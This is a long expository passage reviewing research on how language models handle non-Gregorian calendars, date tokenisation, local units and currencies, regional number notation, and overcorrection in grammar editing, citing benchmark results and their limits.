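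In *Date Fragments*, a test of date reasoning, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) asked which date falls 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. They accepted both 18 November 1997, counting back from 5 April, and 17 December 1997, counting back from 4 May. This is fair to the models, but the scores do not show which reading a model prefers or whether it mentions the other one. The paper also describes human readers as taking "03122025" to be 12 March, although the researchers work in Scotland and France, where the day comes first.

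An assistant can make a date like 03/04/2026 clear to later readers by writing the month as a word. But if it writes "March 4, 2026" in a letter for someone who meant 3 April, the sender can see the mistake, while the recipient can't tell from the letter that the original date was ambiguous.

### Eleven models and the Japanese calendar

*Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on wareki, the Japanese calendar. Five were Japanese-centred, four were English-centred, and the other two were GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. In each of three tasks, the researchers showed a model one or more completed sentences and asked it to finish another.

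The simplest task was to convert years from 1868 to 2019 between the two calendars. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and all five Japanese-centred models were nearly perfect in both directions. The English-centred models varied widely. The larger of two Llama 2 models got more than 90% right in every era, while the smaller one and Mistral 7B did much worse.

The next task was to give the date ten years before or after a given date, and the answer always fell in a different era. This was much harder. All nine Japanese-centred and English-centred models had low accuracy when moving forward from Meiji to Taisho (1912) or from Taisho to Showa (1926), and DeepSeek V3 also had trouble with those boundaries. The Japanese-centred models did better on more recent boundaries. One of them, llm-jp-3-13b, got 99% right from Heisei to Reiwa and 82% from Showa to Heisei. The English-centred models scored close to zero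 even on those.

Some of the wrong answers were years like "Heisei 37", especially at the most recent era change. Others had the right era but were one year out. This is an easy mistake to make because the era changed partway through 2019, so that year is both Heisei 31 and Reiwa 1. Anyone who adds ten years to Heisei 27 and counts those as separate years will get Reiwa 6 instead of Reiwa 7.

The last task was to recall the birth years of 1,200 Japanese people, 300 from each of four eras. Every model was more accurate in Gregorian years than in wareki. The Japanese-centred models were more than three times as likely to give an answer within three years of the correct wareki year as to get it exactly right. Sasaki and colleagues could not tell whether these models recalled the Gregorian year and made an error converting it, or recalled the wareki year only approximately.

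The finding closest to false correction also comes from this task. Each wareki question followed three examples with birth years in wareki, but the Japanese-centred models still sometimes answered with a Gregorian year, particularly for people born in recent eras.

The paper's chart of the errors doesn't give rates, so it is hard to say how often this happened. Two of the three Japanese wordings were also ambiguous, because they asked simply for the person's year of birth and only the examples indicated wareki. More importantly, the models were supplying years from memory and had no user's date to alter, so the result can't tell us how often a model would change "Reiwa 8" in somebody's letter. It does show that a Gregorian default can override three examples.

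Sasaki and colleagues suspected that the failures at era boundaries came from the training text. They could check this only for llm-jp-3-13b, the only model they tested whose training text was public. They counted how often wareki years appeared in that text and compared the counts with the model's accuracy at each boundary. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.9959 with the frequency of years in the later era and 0.5086 with the frequency of years in the earlier era.

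This fits the account of defaults above, in which models do worse on forms they have rarely seen. But the correlation is based on four era transitions in a single model. With so few points, anything else that increased from era to era could correlate with accuracy almost as well. In the birth-year task, accuracy did not rise with the frequency of wareki years.

### Six calendars and a conversion tool

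*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, November 2025) is a benchmark that covers six calendars: Gregorian, Chinese, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka (India's national calendar). Each question gave today's date in one calendar and asked for an earlier or later date in another, and one of the two calendars was always Gregorian. For example, a question might give a Persian date and ask for the Gregorian date three weeks later. Other questions asked when a festival would fall, up to five years away.

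The researchers wrote templates for the questions and matching templates for code that calculated the answers. They filled these in for 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060, which produced 37,380 questions. The date questions stayed within ten weeks of 1 July, so they never crossed the Persian new year in March, when the year number changes.

Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, averaged 34.5% accuracy. None scored above 80% for any of the 21 starting dates, and accuracy fell sharply for dates in the future. The near-perfect conversions in the wareki study are consistent with this, because converting a Japanese year takes only one subtraction and the starting year of the era. Converting a Hebrew or Chinese date is harder because it depends on when each lunar month begins and which years have an extra month.

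The models scored 4 to 17 percentage points higher when converting from a Gregorian date than when converting to one. Miao and colleagues suggest that this is because web pages more often start with the Gregorian date and then give its equivalent in the other calendar. The difference puts users who write dates in their own calendar at a disadvantage, because an assistant that needs the Gregorian date has to convert in the harder direction.

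Half of the question formats asked for a yes or no, such as whether a date ten days away was equivalent to a particular Hebrew date. Accuracy was about 19 points higher on these, but the correct answer was always yes, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. Whenever a model answered "no", it rejected a correct date, which is close to a false correction. Interpreting those rejections would also require questions with wrong dates, to check whether the model answered "no" more often when the date was wrong.

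The researchers then let GPT-4o use a calendar converter. The model wrote and ran a short program that called the converter, then used the result in its answer. Accuracy averaged 95.31% across the same dates.

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search | 43.69% |
| OpenAI o1 | 59.29% |
| GPT-4o with the calendar converter | 95.31% |

The gain is large and makes practical sense, since software has converted calendars reliably for decades. But the same converter had produced the answer key. The score therefore shows that GPT-4o could usually write the right request, but not that the dates matched those observed in a given country. If Indonesia starts Ramadan a day later than the converter calculates, the Indonesian date counts as wrong.

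A converter can also default to the Gregorian calendar. One example in this converter's documentation gives the Chinese lunar date of Chinese New Year 2025 as 29 January, which is the Gregorian date. The lunar date is, by definition, the first day of the first month. The error may be only in the documentation, but an assistant that trusted such an output could "correct" a user who was right.

### When a date is split into fragments

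Before a language model processes a date, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, and the splits often don't fall between the year, month and day. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao give the example of "20250312", which can become "202", "503" and "12". The middle token joins the last digit of the year to the month.

They measured the damage with a fragmentation ratio, F, which is 0 for a clean division and rises towards 1:

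F = 0.10 × split + 0.10 × delimiter + 0.05 × (N − N₀) + 0.30 × θ

Here "split" is 1 if the tokenizer breaks up a day, month or year, and "delimiter" is 1 if it loses a separator such as a slash. N is the number of tokens and N₀ is the number in a clean division. θ measures how far the two sets of tokens differ, from 0 if they are the same to 1 if they have nothing in common.

Without separators, 27 October 1606 is written "10271606" in month-day-year order. A clean division is "10", "27" and "1606", but Llama 3 produces "102", "716" and "06". This breaks up the parts of the date, which adds 0.10 to the ratio. The terms for lost separators and differences in token count are both zero, because the date has no separators and both versions have three tokens. The versions share no tokens, so θ is 1 and adds 0.30, which brings the ratio to 0.40.

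Across six models and four historical periods, more fragmentation went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.61). The correlation was weaker across six date formats, at −0.42. The paper is inconsistent about whether separators increase or reduce fragmentation, but GPT-4o mini was more accurate with them, getting 71.2% right when dates had slashes, as in DD/MM/YYYY, and 61.2% when the same digits ran together.

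The way tokenisers split numbers can't fully explain trouble with a Thai year. Tokenisers that take three digits at a time split 2026 into "202" and "6", and its Thai equivalent, 2569, into "256" and "9". Month names are treated less equally. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, keeps "October" whole but splits the Islamic month Rajab into "Raj" and "ab".

That example comes from a follow-up, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in which Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote the dates in several formats, including Hijri and Chinese lunar ones. In date arithmetic, fragmentation was closely tied to errors in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89) but hardly at all in English (−0.17). The researchers suggest that models learn to reassemble fragmented dates in languages that are common in their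 training data.

In English, German and Chinese, a better predictor of accuracy was how neatly a model ordered years in its internal numbers. The researchers tested whether a simple linear formula could recover the year from those numbers. These are correlations, and only two languages represent those with less training text. The study reports accuracy by language, not by calendar, so it does not show how much harder Hijri dates were than Gregorian dates in the same language. Bhatia and colleagues also describe the Hausa dates inconsistently. Their examples have Hijri years, but their appendix describes Islamic month names combined with Gregorian years.

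### Results from 2026

Newer models do better on some date problems, but the results are only weak evidence of how well they handle other calendars. Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, gave 13 models sets of clues, such as a historical event, a weekday and a zodiac year, and asked for every date that fitted. GPT-5 solved 55.3% without tools, and no other model reached 37%. When the researchers replaced clues that required outside knowledge with the dates themselves, GPT-5 solved 84.7%, so recalling facts was much of the difficulty. All the answers were Gregorian dates, and the scores combine puzzles that involved other calendars with those that didn't.

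Being able to run code did not help GPT-5 as the converter had helped GPT-4o, and it lowered GPT-5's score on the original puzzles. The puzzles required more than conversion, so this is not a direct comparison, but it suggests that a general programming tool cannot replace one built for converting dates.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on irregularities in civil time, such as the hour skipped when clocks go forward and Nepal's offset of 5 hours 45 minutes from universal time. GPT-5-nano, a small model, correctly answered 73.2% of 500 naturally worded questions. These questions also use only the Gregorian calendar. The models with accuracy scores in these studies were all released before 2026, so the results may understate what the best current assistants can do.

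### Keeping a date as written

In all of these experiments, models had to calculate, recall, compare or convert a date, but the writer of the letter about the land supplied the date and only needs it to appear unchanged. The experiments don't show whether a model would change or query a non-Gregorian date it had been told to keep.

Conversion scores can't settle this, because a model may copy a date that it cannot convert, or change one that it can. A test would have to put such dates in ordinary documents, ask for an unrelated edit and count both the changes and the queries. (A few queries might be reasonable, since 2569 could be a typing mistake.)

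The risk probably grows when the user asks for something that depends on the date. If the writer of the letter asks how many days remain until the handover, the assistant has to decide which calendar 2569 belongs to. Reading it as a Gregorian year adds about 198,000 days to the answer, which the writer will notice. Reading an Ethiopian 2018 as Gregorian is a smaller error, but it makes a future appointment look long past, and an assistant trying to help might then change the correct year to a later one.

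## What goes wrong with local units, currencies and ways of writing numbers?

An assistant that changes 3 rai to 3 acres gets the amount wrong. Misreading the way someone has written a number can also change the amount, sometimes by a factor of a thousand, even if the unit stays the same.

Most of the world uses the metric system. Americans mostly use miles, pounds and degrees Fahrenheit, which people loosely call imperial units. People also still use many older local units, usually for particular goods.

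| Unit | Where | Size | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| jin (斤) | mainland China | 500 g | food in markets |
| geun (斤) | South Korea | 600 g | meat |
| kati | Malaysia | about 605 g | food in local markets |
| pyeong | South Korea | about 3.3 m² | floor area of homes |
| jō | Japan | about 1.6 m², one tatami mat | rooms |
| stone | Britain | about 6.35 kg | body weight |

A Korean flat of 25 pyeong has about 83 square metres of floor. If an assistant changes "pyeong" to "square metres" and keeps the number, it makes a family home sound the size of a single room. The jin and the geun are written with the same Chinese character, but a geun of meat is a fifth heavier than a jin. A geun of vegetables is usually only 400 grams, so a conversion table with one value for each unit will sometimes be wrong.

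Britain mixes metric and imperial units. Road signs give distances in miles, but weather forecasts use Celsius. Garages sell petrol by the litre, while drivers compare cars in miles per gallon. It is therefore normal for a British sentence to contain both miles and degrees Celsius, and an assistant has no reason to make the units consistent. Units that share a name can also mislead, since a British pint is 568 millilitres and an American one is 473.

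### Is 1.500 one and a half?

The same number looks different in different countries, even when everyone uses the digits 0 to 9.

| Convention | One million, two hundred and thirty-four thousand, five hundred and sixty-seven and a half |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain | 1,234,567.5 |
| India | 12,34,567.5 |
| Germany | 1.234.567,5 |
| France | 1 234 567,5 |

In India, commas group the last three digits before the decimal point, then every two digits to the left. This matches the words for large numbers. A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 100 lakh, or ten million, so 12,34,567 is 12 lakh, 34 thousand, five hundred and sixty-seven. An assistant that expects groups of three may treat this as an error. Moving the commas to give 1,234,567 would preserve the value, but adding a digit that seems to be missing, as in 12,034,567, would make the number almost ten times as large.

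Confusing decimal and thousands separators can do more damage. A German who orders 1.500 kg of rice wants one and a half tonnes, but a supplier who reads the figure by the English convention will send one and a half kilograms. A German reader may likewise take an English "1,500" to mean one and a half.

A number is ambiguous only when it has a single mark followed by exactly three digits, as in 1.500, which could mean one and a half or fifteen hundred. The point in 1.50 can't be a German thousands separator because only two digits follow it, and 1.500,00 contains both marks, so the role of each is clear. A leading zero, as in 0.500, shows that the mark is a decimal point. *Notations Around the World* (2010) explains that a simple rule such as "treat a point as a comma" fails because the other mark is usually already the thousands separator.

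*Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) is the most direct recent test of how models handle local number formats in translation. Kaye had five small models translate sentences between English and German, adapting the format of the time, date or number in each. The best model, Qwen3 4B, scored 92.2% on numbers when translating into German and 87.9% into English. SalamandraTA 7B, a model built for translation, scored 43.1% and 30.4%.

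Kaye awarded one point for the right value and one for the right format, so these scores don't show how many answers were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The models also lost many points by changing times for no apparent reason. One turned "14 Uhr" (2 pm) into "2:30 pm". All five models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the results may be weak evidence about the large assistants most people use.

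### Sums in unfamiliar notation

Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, also tested larger models and included Indian grouping. They wrote 336 arithmetic problems in six notations and gave them to nine models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One problem in the German style was 922.436,38 + 4.359. The first number shows which notation is in use, so the second must be 4,359 in English notation. A model that read it as a little over four would give an answer more than 4,000 too small.

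When the researchers accepted answers in any notation, most of the large models did fairly well, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Accuracy fell when the answer had to match the question's notation. The German style was the hardest. Compared with the English style, the odds of a correct answer were about a tenth as high for the German style and about a quarter as high for Indian grouping, after adjusting for the type of calculation, the length of the numbers and the wording of the prompt.

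A notation's frequency in training text does not fully explain this order. Reddy and colleagues sampled four large collections of web text and found the German style in 6.6% of the formatted numbers and the Swiss style, which groups digits with apostrophes, in 2.1%. Yet the models did better with apostrophes. The researchers point out that many strings of digits separated by points are internet addresses, so a model may have seen the German pattern often but seldom in a calculation. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

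Describing the notation in the prompt made almost no difference, while two worked examples raised accuracy by 20 to 60%. Kaye did find a small benefit from stating the rules. Average accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.3%, or from 49.8% to 53.8% if the prompt also named the country, and only the second gain was significant by the study's own test. Someone who writes numbers in the Indian way will probably get better results by showing an assistant two worked examples than by explaining the commas.

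Reddy and colleagues also recorded cases in which a model calculated the right value but didn't write it in the question's notation, although it had been told to. These errors were frequent with the German and Indian styles when the prompt contained no examples. They are the closest thing to silent correction in the research on numbers, because the user wrote in one notation and asked the model to keep to it, but the model used another. However, the model was writing a new number, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would alter one in an existing text.

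The researchers then replaced the digits themselves with those of 20 other scripts. All four large models could convert Thai and Devanagari digits (used in Hindi) into 0 to 9 without a mistake. When they had to do arithmetic in other scripts and answer in the same script, their accuracy fell by 66% to 87% on average. Some of the scripts are very rare, which lowers the average accuracy, but the results for common ones still suggest that a model may read a numeral correctly and then fail to calculate with it.

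There is less evidence on lakh and crore. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) asked 20 models for the revenue of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, from an annual report that gave it in crores. Twelve answered correctly, including three Chinese models (GLM 5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2), but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did not. The paper suggests that crores are unfamiliar to most Western models.

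This was a single question, and another in the same study casts doubt on the explanation. Only two of the 20 models correctly gave the revenue growth of a second Indian company, Bajaj Finance. A growth rate is the same in crores, dollars or any other unit, so the unit can't have been the main difficulty. The paper attributes the errors to the layout of the company's report, which spreads figures over several tables with different financial years. Layout may also explain the difficulty with the Tata question.

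### Which units models choose

Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) studied defaults on a much larger scale in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*. They tested seven open Llama, Qwen and Aya models released in 2024 on three kinds of facts: GDP per person in 148 countries, food prices in the United States and 76 countries that use kilograms, and distances between cities in Germany, Russia, China, Japan and the United States.

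The first prompts did not specify a unit, and the models gave GDP in US dollars 80% of the time and in the country's own currency 17% of the time. They always priced food per kilogram where the data did and per pound for the United States. They gave distances in miles 73% of the time for the United States and always in kilometres for the other four countries.

The defaults therefore depended more on the subject of the question than on any one country's habits. Dollars are also a reasonable choice for GDP, since economists normally use them to compare countries. A default becomes a problem when it makes answers in other units less reliable, so the researchers next asked for each fact in a specified unit.

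They scored an answer by how far it was from the truth, as a share of the true value, and counted any error above 100% as 100%:

score = 100 × (1 − average of min(|answer − truth| ÷ truth, 1))

If rice costs 100 naira, answers of 76 and 124 both score 76, and an answer of 200 or more scores 0. A score of 57 means that the answers were off by 43% on average, with each error capped at 100%, not that 57% of them were right.

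Models scored best with the default unit in 28 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset, and the lead over the next-best unit was statistically significant in 22 of those. In countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram and 29 on prices per pound. Its score for distances in the four metric countries fell much less, from 75 in kilometres to 71 in miles.

Part of the drop for pounds may come from how answers are scored. If a model is asked for the price per pound but gives the price per kilogram, its answer is 2.2 times the correct price and scores 0. If it makes the opposite mistake with American prices, giving the price per pound when asked for the price per kilogram, its answer is 55% too low and scores 45. Scores for American food prices did fall less when the unit changed. The average across all seven models fell from 66 in pounds to 57 in kilograms,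 and Llama 3.3 scored slightly higher in kilograms.

Some of the questions are also ones nobody would ask, such as the price of a Korean geun of steak in Nigeria. The worst scores for distance came from units such as the ken, a Japanese builder's measure of about 1.8 metres, which people do not use for distances between cities. Several of the other units, including the Cape foot and the old Turkish mile, are obsolete. These questions help show whether a model can convert units, but the results for currencies matter more to real users.

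### Rich and poor currencies

The seven models scored 63 on average when asked for GDP in dollars, 53 in euros and 39 in the country's own currency. They scored about one in Uzbek som and Sudanese pounds, so almost every answer in those currencies was useless. Bui and colleagues used the most favourable exchange rate of the year for each currency, so unstable rates are a less likely explanation for these scores.

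The largest models averaged 43 for the currencies of high-income countries. The paper describes this as "34% better" than for low-income countries, which could mean the low-income score was about 32 or 9. Either way, the people most likely to need answers in a weak currency get worse ones.

Writing the prompt in the matching language did not fix this. When asked in Korean for GDP in won, Llama 3.3 still scored 38 points lower than in dollars. With Turkish prompts and lira, the gap was 57 points. These prompts make the intended currency clear, so the model seems to have more trouble working out the answer than recognising what the user wants.

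To answer in won, models have to recall the figure in dollars, recall the exchange rate and multiply. In the first tests, they had to give the final number straight away. When the researchers then let them write out the steps, the models began with dollars in 91% of questions about other currencies.

Explaining the steps first raised the largest models' currency scores from 72% below their dollar scores to about equal. For small models, the deficit only shrank from 77% to 44%. In the paper's results, the largest models' longer answers cost about 300% more to produce than direct answers for currencies, and about 200% more for weights and distances.

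Bui and colleagues regard this as a second unfairness, since people with weaker currencies would pay more for the same quality. The cost matters less where an assistant has a fixed price or would have reasoned anyway. As with the calendar converter above, calling a conversion tool with current rates would also be safer than relying on a rate the model learned in training.

### Knowing the country but not using it

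In those experiments the prompt named the unit, but users often expect the assistant to infer from the conversation which units they are used to. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether assistants do this, using CAPRI, a set of 4,992 conversations about pictures. The users come from Brazil, Britain, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States. In 3,672 of the conversations, the final question asks for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price.

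In one example, a customer gives his name as Antoine and his phone number as 06 12 34 56 78, then asks for the temperature on a thermometer that shows both Fahrenheit and Celsius. The name and phone number both point to France, so the answer should be in Celsius. The researchers graded only the unit, not the reading.

They prepared six versions of each conversation:

1. The question alone.
2. A full conversation with neutral wording in place of the cues.
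3. A conversation that stops after one cue.
4. A conversation that stops after two cues.
5. The full conversation with both cues.
6. The neutral conversation with a statement such as "I am from France".

Each model separately named the user's country and answered the question. With no cues, the models almost never named the right country. One cue raised their accuracy to around 80%, and two made it almost perfect. They chose the right unit 30% to 60% of the time without cues, since a model can be right by luck. With cues, this accuracy improved much more slowly and stayed well below their accuracy at naming the country. Even stating the user's country directly did not completely close the gap. Llama 3.2 11B in particular seemed unable to connect a country with its units.

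The prompt included an instruction for the models to suit the answer to the user's "preference and cultural background". Ordinary users give no such instruction, so the gap could be wider in everyday conversations.

People also make mistakes with units. The researchers asked people who had lived in each country to play the chatbot, and 91% of their answers used the expected unit. The figure was 75% when the user in the conversation was American, a case the researchers included to check whether participants were paying attention.

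Reasoning helped here as it had with currencies. Letting a model think before answering improved its choice of units, and an explicit instruction to work out the user's background first improved it more. With that instruction, the best models chose the right unit about as often as they named the right country, or more often. The larger versions benefited most. In the written reasoning of Qwen3-VL 32B, 97% of the answers drew an explicit link from the user's background to the unit, compared with 71% for the 8B version. (A program detected these links by looking for words such as "so" and "therefore", so the percentages are approximate.)

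This is the clearest evidence of a gap between knowing a convention and applying it. The models had the necessary facts and often needed only a prompt to combine them. But the remedy carries a risk, because an assistant that infers culture too readily may treat a French name as proof of French habits.

### Metric units and American dollars

The models that Miao and colleagues tested had only partly American defaults. When asked where a user was from, with no prior conversation, the models mostly declined to guess. Those that did name a country usually chose the United States, and Qwen3-VL 32B did so 94% of the time. Yet the same models preferred metric units, which most Americans do not use for these purposes.

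Prices were the exception, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite giving every price in dollars when it had no cues and the other models behaving similarly. A search of web text for "USD" returned 113 million matches, about twice as many as for all the other currencies in the study combined. Frequency is a good explanation for the dollar but a weaker one for the other units. Imperial units made up roughly 70% of the matches in web text about speed, yet the models still preferred metric ones.

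The mix of countries also affects how to read the scores. Because most of the ten countries use metric units, a program that ignored every conversation and always answered in metric units and dollars would be right about 74% of the time, according to the dataset's counts. The models initially scored well below that, so they can't have consistently preferred metric units. A rise in the overall score may hide failures with American users and with prices, where the usual default is wrong.

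The scoring did not allow for some genuine local usage. The answer key accepted only square metres for room sizes in Japan and Korea, although several of the people who played the chatbot used jō or pyeong. The models never did. For Britain, the researchers left out distances and room sizes because usage is too mixed for a single right answer. That was sensible for a benchmark, but an assistant talking to a British user has to choose a unit.

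CAPRI's main results also come from conversations in English. In a small trial, Miao and colleagues translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French or Portuguese and gave them to Qwen3-VL 32B. The language alone almost always revealed the user's country, but the model still gave 29% of the prices in dollars when the conversation had no other cues to the country, and 5% when it had some.

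The only closed model in CAPRI was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. Bui and colleagues tested no closed models. Neither result necessarily holds for the strongest assistants of late 2026, many of which reason before they answer.

### Conversions nobody requested

In both studies, the model chose a unit or supplied one on request. Neither study tested whether the model would replace a unit the user had already written.

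No published test appears to measure how often assistants make such conversions without being asked. The closest research is on translation, where converting units is often welcome. *Joint translation and unit conversion for end-to-end localization* (2020), from Amazon, trained a system to convert units as it translates, so that "approximately 500 miles" became "ungefähr 800 km" in German. This helps readers of a travel article, but in a contract or a witness statement it would replace what somebody actually wrote.

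Even when a conversion is wanted, an error in it can go unnoticed. In one example, the Amazon paper converts 30 March 2019 to Rajab 1441 in the Islamic calendar, but the correct year is 1440.

*ACES* (2022), a collection of tests for the automatic scores that grade translations, includes errors where the unit changes but the number doesn't, as when three rai become three acres. It gives a German sentence about water flowing over a dam along a stretch of 100 feet. An English translation with 30.5 metres should score higher than one with 100 metres. Neither this test nor the scoring that Laban and colleagues used can penalise an accurate conversion that nobody requested.

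The translation instructions for *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a set of exam questions in many languages, told the model to keep every dollar sign and not to convert amounts into local currency. A converted price could make the listed answers wrong. The instruction was a precaution, and it does not show how often the model would have converted amounts without it.

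## What happens when the assistant has been asked to correct or clean up?

A user who asks an assistant to correct a text invites changes and implies that the text contains errors. Suppose the writer of the letter about the land types "Sutrisno will handed over the 3 rai" and asks the assistant to fix any mistakes. The letter contains one mistake, the verb, and four correct forms that are rare in English: a family-first name, a mononym, a Thai unit and a Thai year. It makes sense for the assistant to be more suspicious of anything unusual than if it only had to print the letter, but nearly everything unusual in this letter is right.

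How often an assistant is right to suspect an error depends on how many errors the text contains. Suppose an assistant fixes 90% of the errors in a 1,000-word text but also changes 1% of the correct words. If 100 words are wrong, it makes 90 good changes and 9 bad ones. If only 10 are wrong, it makes 9 good changes and about 10 bad ones, so just over half of its changes do harm. This assistant therefore helps a careful writer with an unfamiliar name less than it helps a careless writer. An assistant that returns a text unchanged may also look as if it hasn't done the job.

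### Names in a spell-checker's dictionary

A basic spell-checker marks any word that is missing from its list, including names. A British campaign called I Am Not A Typo checked names given in England and Wales against Microsoft's UK English dictionary and reported that the dictionary flagged 41% of them.

The campaign did the testing itself, so the figure is not independent. It is also a share of names, not people, so a name with thousands of bearers counts the same as one with a handful. Rare names are the most likely to be missing from a dictionary, so the share of people affected was probably well below 41%.

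A dictionary is easy to repair because a company can add names to it and anybody can run the same names again to see if the fix worked, but a language model has no such list to extend.

However, a spell-checker with a longer list of accepted names can miss more errors. Teh is a surname in Malaysia and Singapore, and a spell-checker that accepts it will miss the common error of typing "Teh" for "The" at the start of a sentence. A language model can use the surrounding words to tell the banker Teh Hong Piow from a typing slip, so in principle it could do better than a dictionary at both accepting names and catching errors.

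### Overcorrection and the F0.5 score

Grammar correction goes further than spell-checking, because the system rewrites the sentence instead of underlining a word. Researchers call edits to text that was already correct overcorrection. They also distinguish minimal-edit correction, which repairs grammar, spelling and punctuation and leaves everything else alone, from fluency correction, which may rephrase a sentence to make it sound more natural. Language models often make fluency corrections when asked for minimal edits.

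The usual score for minimal-edit correction is F0.5, which combines precision (the share of edits that were right) and recall (the share of errors that the system fixed):

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R ÷ (0.25 × P + R)

The formula gives precision more weight than recall. A system with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 67, but one with 40% precision and 80% recall scores only 44. The more familiar F1 score weights the two equally and would give both systems 53. Researchers prefer F0.5 here because the task is to change only what is wrong. A false correction may cause a learner to unlearn something that was right, while a teacher can point out a missed error later.

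In the letter about the land, an assistant that fixed the verb and also changed the four valid forms would have perfect recall but only 20% precision, for an F0.5 of 24. The score would not show that one of the bad edits had changed the size of a piece of land, because a wrong surname and an unnecessary comma each count as one false correction.

### Voting on edits

Two studies from 2026 reduce overcorrection without retraining the model. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) had a model correct each sentence eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A program then listed the edits in each version and kept only those that appeared often enough. They set the threshold for each model and dataset by trying different values on separate sentences. The idea is that there are few ways to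 fix a missing article but many ways to rephrase a clause, so necessary edits should recur and stylistic ones should vary.

The table gives results for CWEB-G, a collection of English sentences with few errors, where overcorrection does the most damage. "Single" means the model wrote one version, picking the most probable token at each step.

| Model | Precision, single → voting | Recall, single → voting | F0.5, single → voting |
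|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 → 40.8 | 63.9 → 52.1 | 33.0 → 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 → 37.9 | 61.5 → 33.1 | 22.9 → 36.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.0 → 42.0 | 53.5 → 46.8 | 38.5 → 42.9 |

Voting nearly doubled Llama's precision but reduced the share of errors it fixed from three-fifths to a third. Even with voting, most of the edits by all three models did not match the answer key. On essays by English learners, which contain more errors, Llama's precision was 52.3 even without voting. This matches the effect of the error rate in the 1,000-word example, although the types of text also differ. Voting raised all three models' scores in Czech, Ukrainian and Hindi but lowered them in German.

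In another example from Goto and colleagues, a learner had written "when the semester start" and "travelling" in the same sentence. Llama corrected "start" to "starts" but also changed "travelling" to the American spelling "traveling". The American spelling remained when an edit needed four votes out of eight, but not when it needed seven. The model made this false correction in at least half of its attempts, so it was not a random slip.

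This suggests a limit to voting as a remedy for false corrections. Voting removes edits that vary from one attempt to the next, but it can't remove an edit that a strong default leads the model to make every time. If a model changed "Kim Min-ji" to "Min-ji Kim" in all eight versions, the edit would pass any threshold.

### Correcting many sentences at once

The other remedy is to send sentences to models in numbered batches, a common way to reduce costs. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) found that batching also improved the corrections. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 33.8% of sentences unchanged when given one per request and 50.5% when given 120. The share for Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 43.8% to 80.7%.

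As the number of sentences in a batch increased, precision rose and recall fell. For the strongest models, F0.5 was highest at about 15 sentences. Scores on an automatic measure of fluency were best with one sentence at a time and declined with larger batches, because the models left more awkward phrasing in place.

The "larger context" in the title refers to a batch of unrelated sentences, which gave the models no information about the writer or the setting that would help them recognise a convention. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a model has limited attention to divide among the sentences, so it concentrates on the obvious errors and skips stylistic changes. They did not test this explanation.

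They also tried more explicit instructions. A plain request to fix all grammatical and spelling errors produced many edits and low precision. Telling the models to make minimal, precise edits and not to paraphrase raised F0.5 for six of the seven models, but reduced recall by 6 to 22 points. The researchers then added eight examples and a list of 25 kinds of error, and used a model to help refine each prompt through about a hundred versions.

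On a standard test of learners' essays, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a precision of about 53% when given the plain request and one sentence at a time. Its precision was 74% with the examples, the list and batches of 15, and the refined prompt raised it to 82%. Its final F0.5 of 78.32 was almost equal to the 78.70 of the best model trained specifically for the task. How much a strong model overcorrects therefore depends partly on how people ask. But with the prompt that worked best for Gemini, Qwen3 8B fixed fewer than 7% of the errors in a development set.

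Neither study reports separate results for names, and neither was designed to test dates, units or customs. Karpo and Chernodub used only English learners' essays. A list of errors the model may correct might not protect names either, because grammar checkers are supposed to fix spelling. If a model takes "Sutrisno" for a misspelling, a rule against paraphrasing won't stop it from changing the name.

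### From correction to polishing

People often ask an assistant to improve a text, not just correct it. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a writer's background disappears as the editing gets heavier. They took 450 essays by English learners, covering nine native languages, and made several edited versions. They hid personal names, places and nationalities, then asked GPT-4o to identify each writer's native language.

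| Version of the essays | Native language identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% |
| Minimal corrections by human experts | 85.1% |
| Minimal corrections by a specialised system | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to correct the grammar | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to paraphrase | 28.7% |

After the experts removed the errors, GPT-4o could still usually identify the language, so most of the traces that revealed it were not mistakes, at least by the experts' standard. GPT-4o mini also had instructions to correct grammatical errors, but it removed far more of these traces. The difference between 85.1% and 64.9% is therefore a fair indication of overcorrection.

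Some traces are only awkward phrases that the writer might be glad to lose, but others may belong to a recognised way of writing. One writer whose native language was Hindi began several statements with "As we know", which the researchers connect with patterns in Indian English. The grammar corrections kept the phrase, but the paraphrase used it less.

### Does "kindly do the needful" survive?

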